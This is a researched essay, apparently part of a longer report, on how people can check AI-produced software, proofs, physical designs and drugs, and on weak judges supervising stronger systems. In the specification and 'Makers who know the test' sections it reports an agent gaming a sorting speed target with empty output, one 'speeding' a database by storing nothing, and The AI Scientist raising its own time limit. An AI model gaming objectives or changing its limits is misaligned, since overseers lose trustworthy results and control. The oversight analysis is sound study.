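SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of AI programming, was itself flawed. Each of its 500 problems gives an AI model a description of a real software fault and the code from before the fix. The model changes the code without seeing the tests, and succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the ones that used to pass still do. OpenAI had three experts check every problem before it published the set in 2024. By February 2026 it had stopped reporting scores, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons.

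OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models could not solve reliably, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems. Some tests were too narrow. In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests were too wide. One problem's description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also check fixes for two other faults.

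About 82 problems in the audit were flawed, which is 16 percent of the whole set. The best models were then scoring about 81 percent, so the tests may account for much of the gap between their scores and a perfect one. A model could solve some of the flawed problems from memory. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, which had been public for years. The tests for one nearly impossible problem required a setting that the description left out, and GPT-5.2 solved it after recalling the setting from the software's release notes.

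These flaws made correct programs fail. METR studied the opposite error, where flawed programs pass, by having maintainers review AI-written patches that had passed the SWE-bench tests. After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR estimates that they would have refused to merge roughly half of the patches. Some were badly written, others broke something elsewhere in the project, and a few did not fix the original problem. The AI models dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer normally would.

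Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe FrontierCode as a test of whether a maintainer would merge a change. They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. For the second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task turning work from their own projects into problems with detailed grading criteria. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and the remaining criteria contribute to a weighted score.

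The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness, by which Cognition means meeting requirements that a good programmer would infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if someone reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a neighboring part, a thorough agent fixes both.

Scores fell under the stricter grading of version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6 percent on the previous version to 45.5, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 dropped from 44.2 to 17.7, which widened the gap between them from ten points to almost 28. Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced that model in November 2026. A solution can pass every blocking criterion and still lose points, so these scores are not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. But they leave little doubt that the best models often miss something that matters to maintainers.

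Tests of this quality take a lot of work. Forty hours of a senior developer's time is reasonable for a benchmark task that many models will attempt, but nobody will spend that long on an ordinary pull request. In 80 percent of the tasks, Cognition's final reference solution differed from the one the experts' project had merged, and one of Cognition's AI auditing agents found a security flaw in a merged solution.

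### Sending a proof with the program

In the mid-1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee worked out proof-carrying code, in which the maker supplies the proof. It works as follows:

1. The recipient publishes a policy that every program must obey, for instance that it may read only from the memory assigned to it.
2. The maker writes a program and a proof that the program obeys the policy.
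3. The recipient's own software scans the program and works out exactly what a proof would have to establish.
4. A small checker tests whether the supplied proof establishes it. If it does, the recipient can run the program without monitoring it.

In step 3 the statement comes from the program that the recipient is about to run, so a maker cannot send a proof about some other program. Suppose the code reads item i of an array with n items, inside a loop that runs while i is at least 0 and less than n. The software works out that the proof must show

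if 0 ≤ i and i < n, then item i exists

which is immediate. If someone alters the loop so that it runs one step too far, the condition becomes i ≤ n, the statement is false when i = n, and no valid proof exists. The recipient never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, which Rice's theorem makes impossible in general.

Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system. Checking a proof took a few milliseconds. The maker did the hard work, and the recipient had to trust only the policy, the scanning software, the checker and the computer. The checker can also come with a proof of its own, as one of Lean's newer kernels does. The difficulty was producing the proofs, which software could do for simple policies about memory but people had to do by hand for richer requirements.

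### A specification for sorting

Richer requirements are also easier to get wrong. The earlier example of a sorting program that returns an empty list is worth working through, because each attempt to repair its specification lets in another bad program. Call the input list L and the output list S. The first specification asks only for ordered output:

for every i from 1 to length(S) − 1, S[i] ≤ S[i + 1]

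If S is empty, there is no such i, so the requirement holds automatically. A proof assistant will accept a one-line proof that the program meets its specification on every input.

Suppose people then add that S must be as long as L and contain only values from L. A program that finds the smallest value and repeats it still passes. Given 3, 1, 2 it returns 1, 1, 1. What finally works is to count:

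for every value v, v occurs in S exactly as often as in L

If a sorting program's output must be in order and must be a rearrangement of the input, then a list of numbers has only one possible output. But this specification doesn't limit the running time. A program could meet it by trying every arrangement until it finds an ordered one, and 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements.

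No honest programmer would submit the empty-list program, but an AI agent told to make sorting as fast as possible might, because returning an empty list is the fastest way to produce a sorted result. An agent made a database faster by not storing anything for the same reason.

People can guard against this by testing the specification before they ask for a proof. They write down some plainly wrong outputs, such as the empty list and the repeated 1, and confirm that the specification rejects each of them. This takes minutes for sorting, but it takes imagination for a large program, and a far more capable AI may think of a loophole that the people checking its work did not.

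### What verified systems have cost, and where they failed

The standard example of a large verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls access to a computer's memory and processor. Gerwin Klein and colleagues described its proof in 2009. The core has about 8,700 lines of C code and took roughly two person-years to design and write. Proving that the code does what its specification requires took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools, and the proof ran to some 200,000 lines. Few organizations were willing to put about ten times as much work into proving a program correct as into writing it.

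Independent testing suggests that such proofs are worth having. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that the machine instructions it produces behave as the C program does. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues described testing compilers with a tool that writes random C programs, compiles them with several compilers and compares what they do. They reported more than 325 bugs in the compilers they tested. CompCert produced wrong code in a few cases, all because of parts that the proof did not then cover. They found no such errors in the verified part after about six years of processor time.

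In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and have to agree with each other. Some of the bugs crashed servers or caused wrong answers. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered, but each proof relied on an assumption that was false. Most of the bugs were in the code that connected the verified part to the network and the operating system, and others were in the specifications or in the tools that checked the proofs.

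In both the CompCert and distributed-systems results, the proofs were reliable about the statements they proved, and the bugs were in the unproven parts around them. People who know this can concentrate their reading and testing on a much smaller area. But a hostile maker could also use this knowledge to decide where to put a fault, and Fonseca and colleagues studied systems whose makers had every reason to get those parts right.

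### What AI has done to the cost of proofs

By 2026, AI systems were writing huge numbers of proofs about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Such work had previously taken experts years. During the project, Claude also found bugs that had long gone unnoticed.

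*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs in its title, while Keles speaks of a billion lines. Even 180 million lines is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, and would have taken 18,000 person-years at the seL4 team's rate of about 10,000 lines per person-year. This comparison overstates Claude's achievement, because machine-written proofs tend to be wordy and seL4's specification was much more demanding, but no human team could have attempted anything on this scale.

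The proofs are about the compiled code, the instructions that the computer runs, so people don't have to trust the compiler. A security firm has applied the same idea to a whole program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about everything the program does on an ordinary Linux computer. AI models worked on the proof under expert guidance. Keles welcomes this approach but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem. People still have to trust formal descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs programs, and mistakes in either could undermine the proof.

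The value of these proofs also depends on which property they establish. Keles describes the property in Anthropic's project as freedom from crashes. This requirement is the same for every library, so people can write it once and examine it carefully, but a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. Lorica gives an example of a requirement that concerns a program's purpose. Kim Morrison's lean-zip compresses data, and a Lean proof shows that decompressing the result always restores the original. Users care about this property most, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

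*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had Claude translate a software toolkit into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't settle whether the code is correct, because a proof shows only that Claude's description of the toolkit meets requirements that Claude chose. In their view, the main difficulty is no longer proving things but deciding what to prove and how to model the program. Their firm sells help with those decisions, but the sorting example supports their view.

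Keles adds that when people heard seL4 or CompCert was verified, they assumed its specification was serious, because researchers had staked years of work on it and others had reviewed it and built on it. Even so, both programs had bugs. Keles guesses that AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, and nobody has reviewed most of those specifications as carefully. He wants people to name the properties that have been proved instead of calling a program verified.

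### A ledger of flaws waiting for people

Cheap production does not help much if people can't deal with what it produces. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used Claude to look for security flaws in established software such as Linux and OpenSSL. It says little about the quality of AI-written code, but it is a good public record of how fast people can handle an AI system's output. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for November 2:

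| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. Even if the firms did all their reviewing in the seven months after the project began, they would need nearly three more years at that pace to review the other 31,590 candidates, not counting new ones.

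The project also keeps a ledger of each flaw that it has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who found 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had received. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity writes that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

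KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains the difference between the two counts of fixes. The dashboard's 629 include every flaw that maintainers have patched, whether or not they answered the report, and 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws. Garrity's picture of a stalled project is somewhat too bleak. In May the dashboard showed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, according to a message archived by Openwall (2026). The share with a patch has since doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number reported and still unpatched has roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

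Anthropic responded to the backlog by letting maintainers ask for findings that nobody had reviewed. It wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Under this arrangement, maintainers do the checking instead, but there is no less of it to do. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had analyzed 34 by early November. He judged that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as minor. The outside firms had confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes real bugs that a maintainer would see no need to fix.

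Disagreement about how serious flaws are adds to maintainers' work. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. KIberblick's own, much smaller search has produced 120 findings in 15 projects, and the site says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. It attributes this to checking every finding and attaching a demonstration that the maintainer can repeat. Such a demonstration works like a certificate, but someone still has to write the patch and check that it breaks nothing else.

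AI systems can also write patches, but a maintainer has to read or test each one. Proofs could spare people some of this work by ruling out a whole class of flaws in advance. In many of the flaws Anthropic has published, a program writes outside the memory set aside for it, and one general specification covers all of these. In the chat program Rocket.Chat, however, Claude found a way for someone without a valid login to gain administrator rights. To prove that no such route exists, people would first have to write down who is allowed to do what in Rocket.Chat.

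## Physical designs and the limits of testing

A proof about a program can cover the exact instructions the computer will run, but a proof about a physical device covers only a mathematical description of it, and the metal or silicon may behave differently. People therefore mostly have to build the device and test it, as they have done since the 1990s with machine-made designs that nobody could explain.

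### Thompson's circuit

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a computer evolve an electronic circuit by trial and error. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, at 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by producing a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. Thompson used a chip on which software sets the function and connections of each component, called a cell, and he limited the circuit to 100 cells. According to his paper, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), many people thought this would be impossible. One cycle of the slower tone lasts about 200,000 times as long as a cell takes to react, and the circuit had no clock or other timing parts.

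A string of 1,800 zeros and ones set the functions and connections of the cells. The computer started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and scored how much the average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. It then made new strings by combining the bits of existing ones, choosing high scorers more often, and changing two or three bits at random. None of the original 50 circuits could distinguish the tones. After about 4,100 generations, which took roughly two weeks, the best circuit did so without visible error.

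Thompson then held cells at a constant output to find out which ones the circuit needed to work well, and it needed 32. Some of the 32 had no chain of connections leading to the circuit's output. One of them sent its output nowhere, yet holding it constant severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

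He and a colleague later examined the circuit more closely. They found that it responded correctly to a pulse's length within 200 billionths of a second of the pulse ending, although they could detect no activity in it during the pulse. A computer simulation of the circuit didn't work, and neither did a copy they built from separate small chips. They guessed that a tiny unintended store of charge slowly filled or drained during each pulse, but they could not confirm it.

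The circuit also depended on its surroundings. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, though another 100 generations of evolution produced a circuit that worked perfectly there. It also performed worse on a second chip of the same type. The circuit worked properly over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius in which it had evolved, but made errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. The computer had scored every circuit on one corner of one chip, so nothing favored circuits that would work elsewhere. Thompson proposed scoring future circuits on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

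Partial understanding of the circuit was useful, even though the researchers still didn't know how it measured time. Some circuits work normally for a long time and then suddenly misbehave, which tests of half a second per tone would not reveal. But the analysis showed that the whole circuit returned to the same fixed state every time the input went high, at least a thousand times a second, so it was very unlikely to start misbehaving over months of use. The researchers could therefore rely on this argument instead of an extremely long test.

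### Radio chips that people cannot explain

Wireless chips contain small metal structures that route and filter high-frequency signals. Engineers usually start from a familiar shape and adjust its dimensions. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu et al., 2024) describes a different approach from a Princeton group. The group trained a neural network to predict how an arbitrary pattern of metal would behave, which is much faster than a full simulation, and then searched for patterns with the behavior they wanted. The method produces designs in minutes, and James (2025) presents it as a way to cut the time and cost of designing wireless chips. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said that the resulting structures look random and people can't really understand them, but that these structures can work better than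 conventional ones. He added that human designers still have to correct some of the system's mistakes.

Engineers understand these structures better than Thompson's circuit in one important respect, because they know the equations that govern electromagnetic fields. They can check a finished pattern with a slower, more accurate simulation, then build it and measure its response at every frequency they care about. But they can't explain what each part of the pattern is for, so they would have trouble adapting it by hand.

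Other groups have built and measured AI-designed microwave parts. *AI-Powered Inverse Design of Ku-Band SIW Resonant Structures* (2025) describes a series of filters, which pass some microwave frequencies and block others. One neural network proposed the dimensions, and others corrected the remaining errors before the researchers made the filters. According to the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design*, parts designed by a similar method keep working well despite small variations in manufacturing. If so, they avoid the main weakness of Thompson's circuit, perhaps because a simulation doesn't include the quirks of any single piece of material.

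### Experiments and detectors designed by computer

Physicists have explained some machine-made designs after the fact. When Mario Krenn was a student in Vienna, his research group could not find the arrangement of optical parts it needed for a quantum experiment. According to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, he wrote a program in a few hours to try combinations, and it had proposed a solution by the next day. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* recounts that one of the program's later results made so little sense that Krenn at first suspected a bug. He and his colleagues eventually recognized in it a principle from an experiment of the early 1990s, and then used that principle in their own designs. In 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma in Nanjing built an arrangement for entangling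 photons that a successor to the program had suggested, and it worked.

Krenn later turned to gravitational-wave detectors. The LIGO detectors in the United States send laser light up and down two four-kilometer arms, whose lengths change slightly when a gravitational wave passes. Krenn and two LIGO researchers described a flexible grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters with up to several hundred adjustable settings, then ran an optimization program on it for about 1.5 million processor-hours. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) reports 50 designs that outperform Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO design, even after the researchers tuned Voyager for the same task. The work appeared in Physical Review X in 2025 (Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*).

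For the aftermath of collisions between neutron stars, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. It could therefore observe events 4.1 times as far away, and because the volume of space within range grows with the cube of the distance, it should detect about 69 times as many. But these figures all come from simulations.

The researchers explained three designs in detail, after first removing every part that made little difference, mostly with an automated procedure. In a design for observing supernovae, light bounces between two 10-gram mirrors and pushes them slightly, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold and adds little noise. This generalizes a technique physicists already knew. The design for neutron stars was the least intuitive, and the researchers gave up half its sensitivity to get a simpler layout. People may sometimes have to accept a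 worse version of an artifact in order to understand it.

The simulation also left out random motion in the mirror coatings, which the researchers found would produce unacceptable noise after they had simplified the designs. They had allowed distances between mirrors as short as 10 centimeters, so they raised the minimum to 5 meters and ran the optimization again. They say that control of the mirrors, imperfect optics and thermal noise still need detailed study. A design can therefore pass every simulated test and still fail when built, because of something the simulation left out. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* quotes a description of the human role in such work as "doing a lot of baby-sitting".

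Krenn's group has since tried to make the designs easier to understand from the start. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) describes an AI system that writes a computer program for generating experiments instead of proposing a single experiment. Researchers can read the program and look for the general pattern. This won't work for every kind of design, but it suggests that people should ask a capable AI system for an explanation they can use before they try to work one out themselves.

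### How much a clean test record is worth

Suppose a device fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of what happened before. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a device has had no failures in n independent trials, people can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 300 trials without a failure put the rate below about 1 percent at that confidence level. The limit is 3/n because a device that fails at that rate has about a 5 percent chance of getting through all n trials without a failure, and a less reliable device has a smaller chance. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 percent would then take about 470 trials instead of 300.

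The rule works well for moderate requirements but is impractical for strict ones. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show that rate with 95 percent confidence, one unit would have to run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. Even 10,000 units running day and night would take 34 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded from similar arithmetic in 1993 that nobody could establish such reliability for life-critical software by testing.

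Rare faults escape for the same reason. If a fault affects one input in a million, the chance that 100,000 random tests will include such an input is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent

so the fault will escape more than nine times in ten. Catching it with 95 percent probability takes about three million tests. A fault this rare may not matter in a toy, but a device that handles a million inputs a day would fail about once a day.

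These calculations also assume that the failure rate stays constant. Running three million units for 1,000 hours each gives three billion hours of testing, but it would not reveal a seal that always fails after two years. Engineers often speed up aging by heating a part or running it harder than normal. They can convert the result into years of ordinary use only if they understand what wears the part out and how the heat or harder use affects that process.

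Engineers meet aviation's requirements partly by combining tests with backup units. If each of two units fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. Running a hundred units for about four months without a failure would support the 100,000-hour figure. But two copies of the same AI-made design may well fail on the same input, so two different designs would be better, ideally from makers that don't make the same mistakes.

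### Makers who know the test

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. In these tests, a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The software checked for signs such as a steering wheel that didn't turn, and applied the full pollution controls only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would only have strengthened the false impression that the cars met the limits. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

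The rule of three doesn't apply in such a case, because it treats the tests as a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the device. A maker that knows the tests in advance can build a device that passes them but fails in other conditions.

An optimization program can produce the same effect without any intent to deceive. Krenn and colleagues scored each detector at 100 frequencies. When they used fewer, the program produced designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies, which would be useless for observing anything else. Similarly, a quirk in Thompson's measurement at first gave points to circuits that merely connected the input to the output, and evolution got stuck on them until he adjusted the scoring. AI systems can also change the test itself. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own experiments,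 was given a two-hour time limit and changed it to four hours.

People can protect themselves against some of this by choosing the test conditions at random after the maker has delivered the design. Narrow peaks at known frequencies would then give no advantage. Random questions protect the verifier in an interactive proof in the same way, but no theorem shows that a bad device will probably fail a physical test, as one does for a false claim in a proof. A device could also respond to something the testers can't easily vary, such as its age or a particular radio signal. Testing in ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did, makes it harder for a device to detect that it is being tested, but it can't show how the device will behave in circumstances that haven't yet arisen, such as a war.

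### Medicines

Medicine has the longest record of relying on tests instead of understanding. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and John Vane explained its main action in 1971. Regulators have recently approved other drugs whose mechanisms are unclear, and some of these may go unexplained for as long. Doctors can use such drugs because trials compare patients who take them with similar patients who don't, and this comparison doesn't depend on a theory of how the drug works.

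Researchers run these trials in stages so that an unexpected harm affects few people. After laboratory and animal tests, they usually give a drug to a few dozen volunteers, then perhaps a few hundred patients, then hundreds or thousands. In 2006 six healthy men in London received an experimental antibody called TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of a dose that had seemed safe in animals. Within a day all six had multiple organ failure, though they survived. Researchers later found that the relevant immune cells in the test monkeys lacked the molecule that the antibody acts on. The testers had dosed all six men within a short time, and regulators have since advised waiting to see how the first volunteer reacts before dosing the next.

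Even successful trials can miss rare harms. Ruben Duijnhoven and colleagues reported in 2013 that a typical new medicine for a common condition in Europe had been studied in about 1,700 patients before approval. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of them had could still affect up to about one patient in 570. If a million people took the drug, more than 1,700 of them could have that side effect. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the US regulator approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, or 32 percent, a new safety problem later led to a withdrawal, a prominent warning on the label or a public safety notice. The first such action typically came about four years after approval. Only three of the drugs left the market, so most of these discoveries changed how doctors used a drug instead of ending its use.

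Common harms can escape attention as well. The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, won US approval in 1999, and millions of people took it. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial of about 2,600 patients in which 46 people taking the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 taking a placebo. The difference became clear only after 18 months. Many older people have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor would have had little reason to blame the painkiller for a patient's heart attack. Detecting the problem required a comparison group and enough time.

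Thalidomide shows that people can manage a drug's dangers once they know what it harms, even if they don't know why. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children before companies withdrew it in the early 1960s. The drug had looked very safe in rodents, which are largely resistant to this effect. Doctors later found that thalidomide helps patients with a complication of leprosy and with a cancer of the bone marrow, and they prescribed it under strict rules to prevent pregnancy. A Japanese team identified the protein it binds to in 2010, years after doctors had begun prescribing it for these conditions. The rules worked without an explanation because people knew exactly which use to avoid, but they had learned this only from the harm to those children.

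### An AI-designed drug in patients

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually gets worse. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. So people had a proposed mechanism from the beginning, unlike with thalidomide.

A trial published in Nature Medicine in 2025 randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. In the group that took the highest daily dose all at once, the amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98 milliliters, while in the placebo group it fell by 20. The result is encouraging but does not establish how well the drug works, because each group had only 17 or 18 patients and the uncertainty ranges for the two averages overlapped.

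The trial provides even less evidence about rare harms. Of the 71 patients, 54 received the drug, so by the rule of three a side effect that none of them had could still affect more than 5 percent of patients. The trial's twelve weeks were also too short to detect a problem like rofecoxib's. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists found with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, has gone further. In December 2025 Takeda announced that it had succeeded in two large late-stage trials. In both cases AI helped people find a molecule, but patients still had to take it for weeks or months before anyone could learn its effects on them.

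### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

If AI systems produce designs faster than people can test them, untested designs will accumulate. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that this is already happening, based on a survey of 637 scientists. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. According to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

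The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but Codreanu told Hall that 46 percent of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. These figures are self-reported, and the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent users of AI. Google also sells the kind of product it was studying, though this would give it no obvious reason to exaggerate backlogs.

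If AI also helps a laboratory choose which ideas to test, the laboratory may make more discoveries from the same number of experiments, even as its list of untested ideas grows. But Hall points out that while formal rules are enough to check a mathematical proof, someone still has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who builds AI systems for science, told Hall that existing automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

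More robots and laboratories could shorten the wait to begin testing, but not every test itself. A far more capable AI system might design a drug in an afternoon, but if the drug caused a harm that takes 18 months to appear, people would still need 18 months to observe it. They could skip that wait only if they had a model of the human body good enough to predict the harm. They would then have to decide how much to trust the model, especially if the same AI system had made it.

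### When testing is enough

An AI-designed microwave filter for an ordinary radio is a good candidate for use without anyone understanding why its metal has such an odd shape. Engineers can test the filter in a laboratory at the same frequencies, power and temperature as in the radio, and most defects will show up the first time they measure it. If it fails in use, the user loses a signal, and an engineer can put the old part back.

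The case weakens as any of these conditions changes. In an aircraft's landing system, the same filter could contribute to a crash, so its failure rate would have to be far lower than a few weeks of measurements could establish. Doctors can limit the damage from a drug by starting with a few volunteers, but some harms appear late, and stopping the drug doesn't undo a heart attack. Trials also often exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses, who may later take the drug. Regulators partly make up for this by monitoring patients after approval, which in effect continues the test.

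A decision can also become irreversible without anyone noticing. A city that installs an AI-designed control system for its water supply could at first go back to the old one. Ten years later, it may have scrapped the old equipment, and the staff who knew how to run it may have retired. A successful trial at the beginning will be of little help if the new system has a fault that takes years to appear. Keeping the old system in working order costs money, but it lets the city switch back.

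Testing would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a microbe designed to spread through soil and break down a pollutant. A sealed greenhouse differs from open country in ways that might matter, and nobody could recall the microbe after releasing it. People would need a well-supported account of what limits its spread before they released it.

If the maker is dishonest, some of these conditions are less reliable than others. The maker can design a fault to appear late, or only outside the test, as Volkswagen did. It has much less control over how much damage a device can do if people restrict what the device is connected to, or over whether they have kept a replacement. People who distrust a maker should therefore restrict the device's connections and keep a replacement before running another million tests.

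## Experiments in which weaker judges supervise stronger systems

People often want an AI system to produce work that they can neither prove correct nor test before relying on it, such as a summary of a thousand documents or advice on which experiment to run next. Someone then has to judge the work by reading it. Researchers have run many experiments to find out how well a judge less capable than the system can do this, and what kinds of help improve the judgments.

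### Known answers and planted flaws

Experimenters can't score a judge's verdict on an answer unless they know whether the answer is right. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), a talk by a researcher then at OpenAI, describes a way around this problem. Researchers take an AI system's response to a real request and add a subtle flaw to a copy of it. Each judge sees either the original or the flawed copy, chosen at random. Some judges work alone and others have an AI assistant. Because the researchers know where the flaw is, they can count how often each group finds it.

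Other experiments use questions with settled answers. Researchers create a capability gap by recruiting non-experts as judges, having a small AI model judge a larger one, or letting only the stronger system read a text. They also need a baseline, such as the judge's accuracy without help or "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In many studies, the researchers assign that answer so that the adviser argues for the wrong one half the time.

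### Critics that point out errors

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that AI-written criticism helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries, including flaws that human writers had planted to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful criticism, but their own summaries were also harder to criticize.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tried this on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors put bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded each one. They were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example. A critic based on GPT-4 caught substantially more of the bugs than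 these reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

People can also critique an AI model's critiques. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports a test in which an AI model got 46.1 percent of a set of math exam questions right. People who critiqued the model's answers were right 53.1 percent of the time, and people who critiqued the model's critiques were right 56.3 percent of the time. Accuracy rose slightly at each level, but people at the last level were still wrong on more than four questions in ten, which makes them a poor safeguard.

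How much a critic helps also depends on how the judge uses the criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a second copy of it could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the strong model defended its own solution without a critic. In three of five pairings of strong model and judge, adding the critic raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that weights right and wrong solutions equally, though one of these gains halved under a simpler prompt. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference. It was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarize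 the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests running a small trial before relying on a critic. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit over a single critique.

### Debate before human judges

Early debate experiments used short stories that the judges had not read. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from the hidden story. When the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, according to a review of this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Some of the early benefit may therefore have come from debaters giving judges evidence, not from exposing bad arguments.

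More recent studies use questions on which people already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half skeptical, to judge factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after participants questioned two AI debaters for three rounds, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with a single adviser.

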